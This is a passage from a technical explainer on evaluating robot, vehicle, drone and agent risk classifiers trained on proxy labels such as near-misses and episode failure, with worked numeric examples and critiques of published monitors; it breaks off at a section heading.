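# Evaluating risk classifiers trained on proxy labels when no true safety outcome is recorded

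## How a simulation log becomes a risk label

A risk classifier is a model that takes the current state of a robot, vehicle or software agent, sometimes together with an action it is about to take, and outputs a score for the danger ahead. Engineers use the score to decide when to slow the system down, hand control to a backup program or call a person. The classifier learns from past examples, and each example needs a label for whether danger followed. Many examples come from simulators, which can cheaply run a system thousands of times and log every step.

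Those logs seldom record harm, so developers compute proxy labels from events the logs do record, such as passing close to an obstacle, running low on battery or failing the task. The target outcome is the unrecorded harm that developers care about. A classifier can match its proxy labels almost perfectly while how well it predicts the target outcome remains unknown.

### Why logs rarely record harm

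Harm is rare in a system good enough to deploy. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) puts the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic near zero. It therefore measures safety by the minimum time-to-collision in each run, roughly the seconds left before two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed. If one run in 10,000 ends in an injury, estimating the injury rate directly by plain sampling takes about a million runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to this rarity combined with the huge number of variables in a traffic scene.

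When violations are rare, risk classifiers are harder to test as well as to train. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) measures how often a learned "hazard critic" classifies dangerous actions as safe. No violations occurred on two of its simulated tasks, so the error rate there has a denominator of zero and is undefined.

Other harms never occur because the simulator does not model them. A delivery-robot simulator may include wheels, walls and a battery, but no pedestrian who could trip while stepping aside. Researchers then have to decide what counts as harm. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, tested a safety monitor on Cart-Pole, a toy problem in which a cart slides along a track to keep a pole upright. The episode (one run of the simulator from start to end) stops if the pole tips beyond 12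 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. They count only the straying as unsafe, because the cart could pass the border and cause damage. Researchers who imagined a heavy pole and a bystander would have counted the tipping as unsafe too.

The same problem occurs with software agents. *SafetyDrift* (2026) labels 85% of the steps in its sandbox runs using fixed rules based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was. These rules cannot detect whether the agent removed the confidential parts of an email before sending it, a limitation the paper notes.

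A safeguard can prevent a crash and so hide the risk from the labelling script. If an emergency brake fires at step 140 and prevents a crash at step 145, the script will mark the preceding steps as harmless. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe the general problem for algorithms that help people decide on bail, loans or medical treatment. The decision changes the outcome, and the data include only the outcome of the decision people made. A simulator, unlike a hospital, can avoid this problem by running without the safeguard. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, wanted to predict the collisions of a simulated robot for clinical logistics. They froze its driving policy and ran it for 50,000 episodes without a recovery controller, so the collisions stayed in the log.

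### The target outcome, the proxy label and the score

Guerdan and colleagues use separate symbols for three easily confused quantities: Y* for the target outcome, Y for the proxy label and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Someone chooses how to define Y as a stand-in for Y*, for instance by deciding that passing within half a metre counts as danger. The classifier is then trained to predict Y from the current state. Held-out data include Y but not Y*, so they can test the classifier's predictions of the proxy but not the choice of proxy. A strong test result therefore does not establish that the model predicts the target outcome. The framework leaves out sequential settings such as a robot's log, so its catalogue of biases may be incomplete here, but the distinction between the three quantities still applies.

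The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues credit to Chouldechova and co-workers, is one way to keep the quantities apart. The test is to suppose that a model predicts the proxy label with perfect accuracy and consider what problems would remain. If the label is based on a half-metre rule, the perfect model would flag a robot creeping past a shelf at a distance of 0.4 m but pass one speeding by a toddler at 0.6 m. More data or a larger network would not correct either result.

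Agreement between experts also cannot replace a recorded safety outcome. *MotoSafety* (2026), which predicts collision risk for two-wheelers, had two road-safety experts annotate 2,000 of its 129,209 simulator segments. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), and the paper concludes that the labels are "a robust ground truth". This agreement is evidence that the experts applied their shared coding scheme consistently, but not that the swerves they marked are the ones that injure riders, because both experts could make the same mistake.

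### Building a label for a delivery robot

Take a simulated robot that carries parcels along pavements. At every step the log holds its distance to the nearest obstacle, its battery charge, and a flag that turns to 1 if the episode fails. Write these as $d_t$, $b_t$ and $f_t$. The label for step t is then

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_{t+k} < m \ \text{ or } \ b_{t+k} < \beta \ \text{ or } \ f_{t+k} = 1 \ \text{ for some } k \in \{1, \dots, H\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

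with m = 0.5 metres, β = 10% and H = 20 steps. Suppose the robot passes 0.4 m from a parked bicycle at step 90 and nothing else goes wrong. Steps 70 to 89 get the label 1. Step 90 gets 0, since the formula looks only ahead.

Every symbol in the formula hides a choice that the data did not make.

The margin m decides what counts as a near-violation, a step at which a measured quantity comes within a set distance of a safety limit without crossing it. Here the margin is half a metre at any speed, whether the obstacle is a hedge or a person. Some developers derive the threshold from the data instead. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) marks evasive movements in traffic as critical when they exceed the 95th percentile for that type of interaction in the dataset. "Critical" then means unusual for that dataset, so the threshold is lower for a calmer set of drivers.

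The level β does the same for resource depletion. A 10% charge is more than enough to get back to the dock from fifty metres away, but far too little from three kilometres.

The prediction horizon H is the number of future steps searched for a bad event. Feng and colleagues use H = 40, about four seconds at ten steps per second, and start the search at the present step, so their window covers 41 steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses "horizon" differently. Its label at horizon h covers only one exact future action, so a violation two actions earlier leaves the label at 0. Results at "horizon 5" under the two conventions are therefore not comparable. Labels near the end of a log can also be unreliable. With H = 20, the last 20 steps of a 200-step episode have fewer than 20 steps after them, and the formula labels them 0 if nothing bad happened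 in the steps that remained. That is reasonable if the robot had delivered its parcel and parked, but if a time limit cut the run short, the true label is unknown.

The failure flag has a definition behind it too. Feng and colleagues do not count a timeout as positive unless a collision also falls within the horizon. For the delivery robot, a developer who counts timeouts puts a late parcel in the same class as a fall down a flight of steps. (Giving every step in the window the same label is also only one of several ways to spread a failure over an episode.)

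The word "or" in the label's definition combines three different events into one bit and treats them as equal. *CoFreeVLA* (2026), on two-armed robots, instead stores three values for each planned movement: the smallest distance in millimetres, the time to the first collision, and whether a collision occurs within H. Storing the values separately keeps information that a merged bit would lose, and a developer can still merge them later.

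### Counting the positives

Suppose the simulator runs 100 episodes of 200 steps, which makes 20,000 rows. Twelve episodes fail at the last step. With H = 20, each failure makes the 20 rows before it positive, for a total of 240. The robot also enters the half-metre margin 75 times, for one step each time, which makes 1,500 rows positive. In ten other episodes, the battery drops below 10% at step 160 and stays there, which makes 60 rows positive per episode, or 600 in total. If none of these rows overlap, the log has 2,340 positives, or 11.7% of all rows. Near-violations account for 64% of the positives, depletion for 26% and failure for 10%.

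Those proportions depend a good deal on H, even though the robot's behavior is the same. With H = 5, the same log has 885 positives, 7% of them from failure. With H = 40, again without overlap, it has 4,280 positives, 11% of them from failure.

The assumption of no overlap makes the failure component's contribution to the label look as large as possible. It can hold if the twelve robots got stuck or ran out of time. If they crashed, it is almost certainly false, because a robot normally passes through the half-metre margin before contact, so most of the 240 rows would already be positive as near-violations. The failure flag would then add almost nothing to the label, and a developer could remove it and train practically the same classifier.

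The 240 failure rows also provide less evidence than 240 independent failures would, because they describe only twelve events and neighbouring rows are nearly identical. This is one reason to keep all rows from an episode together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

### What the usual measures report

Suppose a trained classifier gives every row a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the robot stops. The classifier flags 2,600 rows, of which 1,950 are positive. Precision, the share of flagged rows that are positive, is 1,950 out of 2,600, or 75%. Recall, the share of positive rows that the classifier flags, is 1,950 out of 2,340, or 83%.

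AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn positive row above a randomly drawn negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 2,340 positives and 17,660 negatives, which form about 41 million positive-negative pairs. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs that the classifier orders correctly, counting each tie as half.

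The results could look like this when the developer breaks them down. The numbers are invented but consistent with one another.

| Component | Positive rows | Flagged | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-violation | 1,500 | 1,400 | 93% | 0.95 |
| Resource depletion | 600 | 541 | 90% | 0.99 |
| Episode failure | 240 | 9 | 4% | 0.50 |
| All positives | 2,340 | 1,950 | 83% | 0.91 |

The classifier has an overall AUROC of 0.91 but predicts failures no better than chance, flagging 4% of the rows that precede a failure and 4% of harmless rows. When the label's components do not overlap and are all compared against the same negatives, the overall AUROC is exactly the average of the component AUROCs, weighted by their share of the positives: 0.641 × 0.95 + 0.256 × 0.99 + 0.103 × 0.50 = 0.914. Raising failure prediction from chance to perfection would add only 0.05 to the total. Because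 the overall score mostly measures near-violations, developers have to report results for each component, along with its number of events and rows. Precision cannot be split by component in the same way, because a false alarm belongs to no component, unless the classifier has a separate output for each event.

The National Early Warning Score, used in hospitals, is a real case with recorded outcomes. It adds up points for a patient's vital signs. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) tested it against death, unplanned admission to intensive care, and cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Among about 202,000 admissions without a particular risk of respiratory failure, the AUROC was 0.881 for any of the three events, 0.910 for death alone, 0.841 for intensive care, and 0.785 for cardiac arrest, the rarest. The gap is much smaller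 than in the invented table but runs in the same direction, and the combined figure hides it.

The same data show that precision can be low when events are rare. At a threshold of seven points, the score flagged fewer than 2% of the observations not followed by a death, but only 11.2% of the flagged observations were followed by a death within a day.

Averages across classes can mislead in a similar way. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a recall of 96.6% after ten steps on a simulated highway, but their monitor ultimately predicted 40 of the 59 safety violations, or 68%. The 96.6% figure weights each class's recall by the size of the class, and 941 of the 1,000 test episodes were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1% on that measure. The paper also reports a lower, unweighted F1-score of 82.1%, which combines precision and recall and treats both classes equally.

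A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the delivery robot's classifier gives 1,000 rows a score of 0.30, about 300 of them should be positive. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every calibrated score would leave AUROC unchanged but make the predicted risks far too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore advises assessing the two separately. Feng and colleagues gave the two classes different weights in training, which distorts the probabilities, and did not correct for this afterwards, so they describe the output as an uncalibrated risk score. The score can still rank rows well, and at their chosen threshold the classifier reached 90% recall on validation data with false alarms on 1.14% of negatives.

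Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would predict only the probability of the proxy label. A predicted risk of 30% for the delivery robot would mean a 30% chance that at least one of the three events follows, and most of that may be the chance of brushing past a hedge.

With separate components, a developer can at least run a check that Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation, which means training on one proxy and testing on the others. If a classifier trained only on near-violations also ranked the steps before failures highly, that would be some evidence that both proxies reflect a common danger, but the check would produce no such evidence on the invented table.

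### The same construction in a driving dataset

*AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) uses a label of this kind. Language models wrote 300,000 driving scenarios, a highway simulator ran them, and a fixed rule sorted each run into one of four classes. A run is "unsafe" if the car crashes, crosses the stop line on red, or comes within 0.5 seconds of colliding with the vehicle ahead. Any other run is "safe goal" if the car stops at a red light and later crosses on green, "safe stop" if it stops at a red light and does not cross, and "inefficient" otherwise.

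AgentDrive describes these classes as "discrete ground truth categories". They accurately record what the labelling rule returns, but the rule gives some odd results. A car that meets only green lights and drives without fault is labelled "inefficient", because both safe classes require a stop on red. The paper also sets a near-miss threshold of 1.0 second, but the rule never uses it, so a car that comes within 0.6 seconds of a collision can still be labelled "safe goal". *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* raises the case of a driver who runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck from behind. AgentDrive's rule would label that escape "unsafe", the same label it would give the crash the driver avoided. A classifier trained to predict "unsafe" could score well by recognising red-light violations, and only separate results for the three conditions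 would show whether it can also predict crashes.

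## Episode failure as the label: robot failure predictors

AgentDrive's rule labels whole runs, but a monitor that warns a robot during a run needs a label for every step. In robot manipulation, the log often holds only one outcome per episode, such as whether the cup ended up on the plate. Nobody records when the episode went wrong, and there may be no clear moment to record. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a difference of less than a millimetre can decide whether a grasp succeeds, even when the approach looks identical. Developers therefore use a rule to label each step from the episode's outcome, and the choice of rule affects what the classifier learns.

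### One failed run under four rules

Suppose a robot fails a run of 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99. It makes its decisive error at step 60, when it grips a mug badly, and the run fails at step 99.

The simplest rule, which Yang and colleagues use, labels every step with the episode's outcome. All 100 steps get the label 1, including the 60 before the error.

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a risk label that increases linearly over a failed run. In a failed run of T steps, step t gets the label t/(T−1), and in a successful run every step gets 0. In the example, step 59 gets 0.60 and step 60 gets 60/99, or 0.61, so the label barely changes when the error occurs. *REAP* calls this target "a weak trajectory-level risk proxy" and does not claim that it locates the failure.

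A 20-step prediction horizon, applied as for the delivery robot, marks steps 79 to 98. It leaves steps 60 to 78 unmarked, although the mug is already slipping.

Another option is to label each step with the highest cost from that step to the end of the episode. A cost is a penalty that the simulator records when the robot breaks a constraint. On the example run, this rule gives the same labels as inheritance because only the last step has a cost. The two rules would differ if the robot knocked over a glass at step 30 and then finished its job. Steps 0 to 30 would get the high value and later steps the low one, whereas inheritance would mark the whole run as safe.

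The hazard critic in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* starts from the worst future cost but does not take the logged ending as given. It estimates the best ending that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could still reach. Let h(s) be −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. The value of taking action a in state s is then

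$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a$$

A value above 0 means that nothing the robot does afterwards can prevent a violation. If failure counts as a violation and the bad grip makes failure unavoidable, the exact value is −1 for every action before step 60 and 25 from step 60 onwards. Of the four rules in the table, only this one changes at the error.

| Rule | Step 30 | Step 60 | Step 78 | Step 90 |
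|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step inherits the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear rise | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Failure within the next 20 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hazard critic, exact value | −1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

No log contains the exact value, so the critic has to learn it. Training moves its estimate for each recorded step towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\, V_h(s')\big)$$

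where s′ is the next state, V_h(s′) is a low estimate of the hazard over the actions that the log contains for that state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The discount brings back a horizon by another route. At k steps before an unavoidable violation, the formula gives 26γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, that stays above 0 for 324 steps. If a violation counted as 1 instead of 25, it would stay above 0 for only 68. Policies trained with the help of this critic met the cost limits on every task in the paper's evaluation, but that result concerns the costs the benchmark records.

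### What a classifier learns from inherited outcomes

Giving every step its episode's final label is less crude than the example suggests. At step 0, a run that will fail may look exactly like one that will succeed, so a classifier has to give both the same score. The best score is the share of such runs that fail. If 30 of 100 similar-looking runs fail, that score is 0.30, and it should rise or fall as evidence comes in. The classifier therefore learns to estimate how likely the run is to fail, which is a sensible thing to predict but differs from whether anything has gone wrong yet.

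Zolfagharian and colleagues trained their 2023 monitor on episode labels and tested it on Cart-Pole, the simulated highway and Mountain-Car, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. An episode is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The monitor receives the agent's Q-values (its estimates of the future reward for each available action) rather than the physical state. The method divides each Q-value by a width d and rounds up, so with d = 5 the values 12 and 14 fall into the same bucket. States whose Q-values fall into the same bucket for every action count as one state. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns from the labelled episodes and then estimates the probability of a violation while an episode is still running. The monitor could predict violations about halfway through an episode. The method assumes a discrete set of actions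 and a policy without randomness.

Yang and colleagues apply inheritance to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their monitor computes three statistics over a sliding window of 30 steps:

- the entropy of the actions, a measure of how varied they are
- how well each action predicts the next
- how strongly an action is tied to the change in the robot's surroundings

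A frozen arm issues less varied actions. An arm that failed to grasp an object but continues as if it were holding it keeps moving, but its movements are no longer related to what the cameras show. A separate small recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, processes each statistic, and the monitor averages the three outputs.

The data comprised 3,065 runs, of which 705 failed, from six models in simulation and on real robots. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, with 0.5 as chance. Across three settings in which training and test runs came from the same model and environment, the new monitor averaged 0.83, while SAFE, an existing classifier that uses the robot model's internal activations, averaged 0.82. On AUROC, SAFE averaged 0.91 and the new monitor 0.82. The claim that the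 monitor matches the strongest baselines in familiar settings is therefore supported by balanced accuracy but not by AUROC.

At its most sensitive setting, the monitor raised its first alarm after 5.5% of the run on average, but it also flagged 42% of successful runs. A stricter threshold delayed the first alarm to 16% of the run and cut the false alarm rate to 9%, while the monitor still caught over 95% of failures.

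### Inherited and linear labels compared

Liu and colleagues compared the two rules. Their monitor combines a detector, which scores the current camera image, with a predictor, which estimates what the detector's internal summary of the image will be after the robot's proposed movement and scores that estimate. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses a threshold. The threshold varies over the run and is set using successful runs reserved for that purpose.

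The paper's main measure, time-weighted accuracy, rewards early alarms as well as correct ones. A failed run scores 1 − t/T if the monitor raises an alarm at step t of T, and 0 if it raises none. A successful run scores 1 if the monitor raises no alarm, and 0 if it does. Time-weighted accuracy is the mean of the average score for failed runs and the average score for successful runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the first frame of every run.

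The comparison used OpenVLA, an open robot model, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Alarm times are fractions of the run, and each missed failure counts as 1.

| Monitor | Label | Balanced accuracy | Mean alarm time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Inherited | 0.797 | 0.925 | 0.498 |
| SAFE | Linear | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.622 |
| Detector of Liu and colleagues | Inherited | 0.669 | 0.946 | 0.465 |
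| Detector of Liu and colleagues | Linear | 0.744 | 0.450 | 0.671 |

With inherited labels, neither monitor did better on the time-weighted measure than one that never raises an alarm. Both monitors raised alarms much earlier with the linear label, but SAFE's balanced accuracy fell by 11 points. A developer who cared only about catching failures before the run ended would have chosen the inherited labels for SAFE.

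The evidence doesn't establish that inherited labels cause late alarms. Yang and colleagues used inherited labels and got alarms in the first sixth of the run, with different features, different thresholds and some different tasks.

The linear label has its own drawback, which is that it can misrank runs at different stages. Ignoring the class weights used in training, the score that minimises the training loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the expected fraction of the run that has passed. A run that is certain to fail should therefore score 0.10 when a tenth of it is over, while a run with only a 20% chance of failing should score 0.16 when four-fifths of it is over. The raw scores would rank the second run as more dangerous. Thresholds that vary with time partly correct this, because they compare each score with those of successful runs at a similar stage.

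With linear labels and both parts active, the monitor had the highest time-weighted accuracy of all methods in four simulated settings, with scores from 0.651 to 0.780. It also had the highest accuracy on two of three real-robot tasks, but SAFE scored higher on the third, folding cloth (0.624 versus 0.603).

### The clock and the task as baselines

Successful episodes usually end early, while failed ones often run until the time limit. A classifier can therefore predict failure from the step number, without any information about what the robot is doing.

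Suppose that 80 runs succeed after 60 steps each, 20 runs fail after 100 steps each, and the risk score is the step number. With inherited labels, 40% of the positive rows come after the 60th step and outrank every negative row. The other 60% are spread over the same steps as the negatives and win half of their comparisons. The AUROC over rows is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Scoring each run by its highest step inflates the AUROC further, to 1, because every failed run then outranks every successful one.

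Yang and colleagues guard against this when computing AUROC by cutting all runs to the length of the shortest successful one before taking each run's highest score. A clock then gives every run the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. The paper describes the cut in connection with AUROC. Its balanced accuracies refer to percentages of progress through a run, and if those percentages are relative to each run's own length, a clock could still help separate failed runs from successful ones.

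In the LIBERO-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the failed runs are all 535 frames long, which suggests that they ended at a time limit. If so, the label of each frame in a failed run is its frame number divided by 534. An alarm that goes off as soon as a run outlasts the longest successful one would catch every failure with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 1. No monitor in the paper scores close to that. The time-weighted measure would lower this alarm's score for being late, but if the longest successful run ended by about frame 320, the alarm would still match the 0.701 that the full monitor scored with OpenVLA.

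Leaving the step number out of the inputs does not remove the problem, because a camera image shows how much of the task is done and a recurrent network can count steps. The remedy is to train a classifier on the step number alone, using the same labels and threshold-setting procedure, and report its result beside the others. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues list such a baseline, so it is unknown how much of either monitor's performance it could reproduce.

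Knowing which task a robot is attempting can also help predict whether it will fail. Liu and colleagues list success rates for π0.5, another robot model, on eight simulated tasks, ranging from 20% for putting bread in a skillet to 72.5% for pressing the button of an alarm clock. A simple rule could raise an alarm at the first frame of every run on the four hardest tasks and never on the others. If the test runs followed the listed rates, with equal numbers per task, this rule would catch 70% of failures and raise no alarm on 72% of successes. Its time-weighted accuracy would be 0.71, compared with 0.701 for the full monitor in that setting. Such a rule works less well for the robot model Fast-WAM, whose success rates vary less between tasks. The best such rule would reach about 0.59 there, compared with 0.651 for the monitor.

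There is also evidence that the monitor uses more than elapsed time and the identity of the task. On OpenVLA, replacing the proposed action with one from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's time-weighted accuracy from 0.683 to 0.618, so the predictor used the action. On the real robot, each task had its own monitor, so task recognition can't explain those results, although each result is based on only 40 test runs.

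### Failure under whose policy?

An episode label records what happened when a particular policy continued from each state. OpenVLA completes 53.6% of its runs on LIBERO-10, and another model, π0, completes 80.4%. When each frame inherits its episode's label, the opening frames of the same ten tasks are labeled 1 in 46% of OpenVLA's runs but only 20% of π0's, because π0 is better at finishing the tasks.

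A classifier trained on one policy's log can therefore be wrong about another policy even if it fits its training data perfectly. Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated their monitor on one model's runs, then tested it unadjusted on the other's.

| Tested on | Trained on | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | π0 | 0.865 | 0.780 |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 0.818 | 0.746 |
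| OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 0.770 | 0.701 |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 0.676 | 0.629 |

The losses are moderate when the monitor is transferred from the worse policy to the better one, and larger in the other direction. Changed labels are probably only part of the reason, since the two policies also move the robot differently and so produce different images and actions.

Some monitors lose far more. When Yang and colleagues moved detectors from π0 to π0.5 on the same tasks, SAFE fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while their own monitor reached 0.90. A version of FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar images and erratic actions, still ranked π0.5's runs with an AUROC of 0.77, but its balanced accuracy was also 0.50. The paper attributes this to a shift in the overall level of the scores, which kept their order but meant the old threshold no longer separated failed runs from successful ones.

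The monitor of Zolfagharian and colleagues uses the agent's reward estimates as inputs and takes its labels from the agent's episodes, so retraining the agent changes both the inputs and the labels.

The exact hazard value does not depend on the policy that produced the log, because it is defined as the minimum over all policies, but the learned critic does, because it can learn only from logged actions. If no logged run recovered from a bad grip, the critic would rate every bad grip as unrecoverable, even if a more skilful robot could put the mug down and try again. Stopping a robot when its monitor gives a warning also changes the policy, which changes what the old labels mean.

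### Failure without harm, harm without failure

In one of Yang and colleagues' real-robot tasks, an arm has to put a cup on a plate. A trial succeeds if the cup comes to rest within the edge of the plate without toppling. Every step of a successful trial would get the label 0, even if the arm knocked a glass off the table or hit somebody's hand on the way.

Harmless failures are common. In another of their tasks, a block that lands in the wrong container counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues show a run in which the gripper hovers beside an alarm clock and never visibly completes the button press. Neither failure injures anyone, but when frames inherit the episode's label, every frame of these runs gets the same label as the frames of a run in which a knife falls on someone's foot.

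A classifier can predict failure perfectly and still predict harm poorly. The cup task has 120 trials, 60 successes and 60 failures. Suppose that ten trials harmed someone or broke something, six among the failures and four among the successes. A perfect failure predictor, with an AUROC of 1 on its own label, would flag all 60 failures. Only six of the flagged trials would be harmful, and four harmful trials would go unflagged. Its AUROC for predicting harm would be about 0.55.

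Labelling specific events narrows the gap between the proxy label and the true safety outcome. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, train separate outputs for collision, getting stuck and failing the task. A simulator can compute contact between two bodies from their shapes and positions, so a collision label can be exact and doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement or an arbitrary slope such as t/(T−1).

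The label is exact about the simulator's event, but that event is still a proxy for harm. A 1 for contact can mean that the arm brushed a curtain or that it hit a child. A robot counts as "stuck" when it makes no progress although its controller commands a motion, whether the arm is pulling at a jammed drawer or pinning someone against a cabinet.

Zhong and colleagues similarly limit what they claim for their own safety mechanism, a fixed check that blocks any movement violating a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings. They say the check determines which constraints the system enforces and does not certify physical safety. No guarantee covers loads missing from the model, sensor blind spots or soft obstacles. Collision labels computed from a geometric model would have the same gaps as the model.

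In 600 simulated episodes, adding the learned predictions to the fixed check raised task success by 7 percentage points (p ≈ 0.014). The gain over a system that only ranked candidate actions was 3 points, too small to be statistically significant at that sample size. The share of collisions that the predictor missed fell from 0.21 to 0.14. The abstract reports this drop "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall is normally one minus that share and so should have risen. Whatever the phrase means, the share covers only collisions that the simulator registered.

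## Distance to a limit and remaining budget as labels: drone flights and robot programs

A robot that completes its task with one second to spare gets the same episode label as one that finishes with minutes left. Labels for near-violations and resource depletion can distinguish these cases. Both are computed from a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the remaining share of the battery, which shrinks as a violation or depletion gets closer. If $g_t$ is the margin at step t, the label is 1 when $g_t < \theta$ and 0 otherwise, where the developer chooses the threshold θ. A simulator can measure most margins exactly, so the errors come from choosing a bad threshold or measuring the wrong quantity.

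### A 1.5-metre rule and three human labellers

Drone testers often set θ at 1.5 metres. In the 2025 round of a competition for programs that generate difficult test flights, a flight counted as dangerous if the drone came closer than that to an obstacle, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports that the competition still measures how critical a test is by the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle.

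In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) compared the 1.5-metre rule with human judgement. They simulated a drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot, with a module that uses a camera to steer around obstacles. The mission had three waypoints, two box-shaped obstacles and no wind. A search program moved the boxes to bring the drone close to them. The same layout can produce a safe flight on one run and a crash on the next, so the researchers flew each layout nine or ten times. One test set came from the original search program, and the other came from a modified version that also favoured layouts where the drone's path varied from run to run.

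Three of the authors then looked at plots of every flight in both sets and independently marked each one safe or unsafe. The majority vote set each flight's label. Under their guideline, a flight that came within 1 metre of an obstacle was always unsafe. A flight whose closest approach was between 1 and 3 metres was unsafe if its path suggested a high risk of collision.

| | Modified search | Original search |
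|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Came within 1.5 m | 42 (22%) | 199 (37%) |
| Unsafe by majority vote | 25 (13.2%) | 138 (25.5%) |
| Disagreement among labellers | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Majority vote differs from the 1.5 m rule | 9% | 12% |

Khatiri and colleagues report that the rule and the vote differed mainly on flights that came within 1.5 metres but that the labellers considered safe. In the first set, the 9% difference is 17 flights, and the counts fit only if all 25 unsafe flights broke the 1.5-metre rule and the rule flagged 17 others. In the second set, the counts imply that the rule flagged 62 to 64 flights that the labellers called safe and missed one to three that they called unsafe. Measured against the human labels, the rule has a recall of at least 98% in both sets, but a precision of only 60% in the first and about 68% in the second.

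If the labellers kept to their guideline, the falsely flagged flights all had a minimum distance of between 1 and 1.5 metres from an obstacle. Within that band, the label depends on the shape of the path. A drone that passes 1.3 metres from a box can drift away from it if the other side is open, but a drone with boxes 1.3 metres away on both sides can't move away from one without getting closer to the other. The minimum distance is the same in both cases. Lowering the threshold to 1 metre would stop flagging the harmless flights in the band, but it would also stop flagging any that the labellers called unsafe.

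Human judgement can reveal cases like these, which a rule treats alike, but it can't establish how often such flights would crash. Drones need to keep a distance partly because a gust could push them into an obstacle, and these simulations had no wind. To find out whether 1.3 metres is enough, a researcher would have to fly the same layouts with random gusts and count the collisions.

The human labels also aren't independent of the rule. The labelling tool emphasised the drone's minimum distance, and the example plots shaded the zone within 1.5 metres of each box. These cues probably caused some of the agreement between the labellers and the rule.

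A majority vote also leaves borderline flights in doubt, because with three voters, one changed vote can reverse a two-to-one result. If 10.5% is the share of flights on which the labellers split, they split on about 20 flights in a set with only 25 unsafe ones, although some of the splits seem to concern a second label described below. A developer could keep the vote shares as labels (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), or report results with and without the split flights.

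The shares of unsafe flights are a poor guide to ordinary flying. The drone kept more than 3.5 metres clear when no difficult obstacles were in its way, but the search program produced many flights near the threshold, where the choice between 1 and 1.5 metres matters most.

### One set of alarms, two labels

The labellers also marked each flight as "certain" if the drone flew smoothly and "uncertain" if it hesitated or moved erratically. Khatiri and colleagues built a monitor to detect the hesitation, hoping it would also predict danger. The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. Its input is the drone's commanded heading over a five-second window. The researchers trained it only on windows after which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from obstacles for 50 seconds, so they also used a distance threshold with a prediction horizon to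 select the training data. The monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, averaged over four windows, exceeds a threshold.

In the first test set, the classifier flagged 30 flights, of which the labellers had called 27 uncertain but only 13 unsafe. Its precision was therefore 90% for uncertain flights and 43% for unsafe ones, with recall of 84% and 52%. In the second set, precision was 96% for uncertain flights and 74% for unsafe ones, with recall of 93% and 87%. On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 metre of an obstacle in one set, and 42 seconds before in the other.

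A better detector of hesitation would not close this gap. Only 16 of the 32 uncertain flights in the first set were unsafe, so a detector that flagged exactly those 32 would have a precision of 50% for unsafe flights (95% confidence interval 34% to 66%). In the second set, the precision would be 74% (67% to 80%). Even these figures may be too high, because the same three people judged both qualities from the same plots, and a jagged line could have made a flight look both hesitant and dangerous.

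### Steps left in the budget

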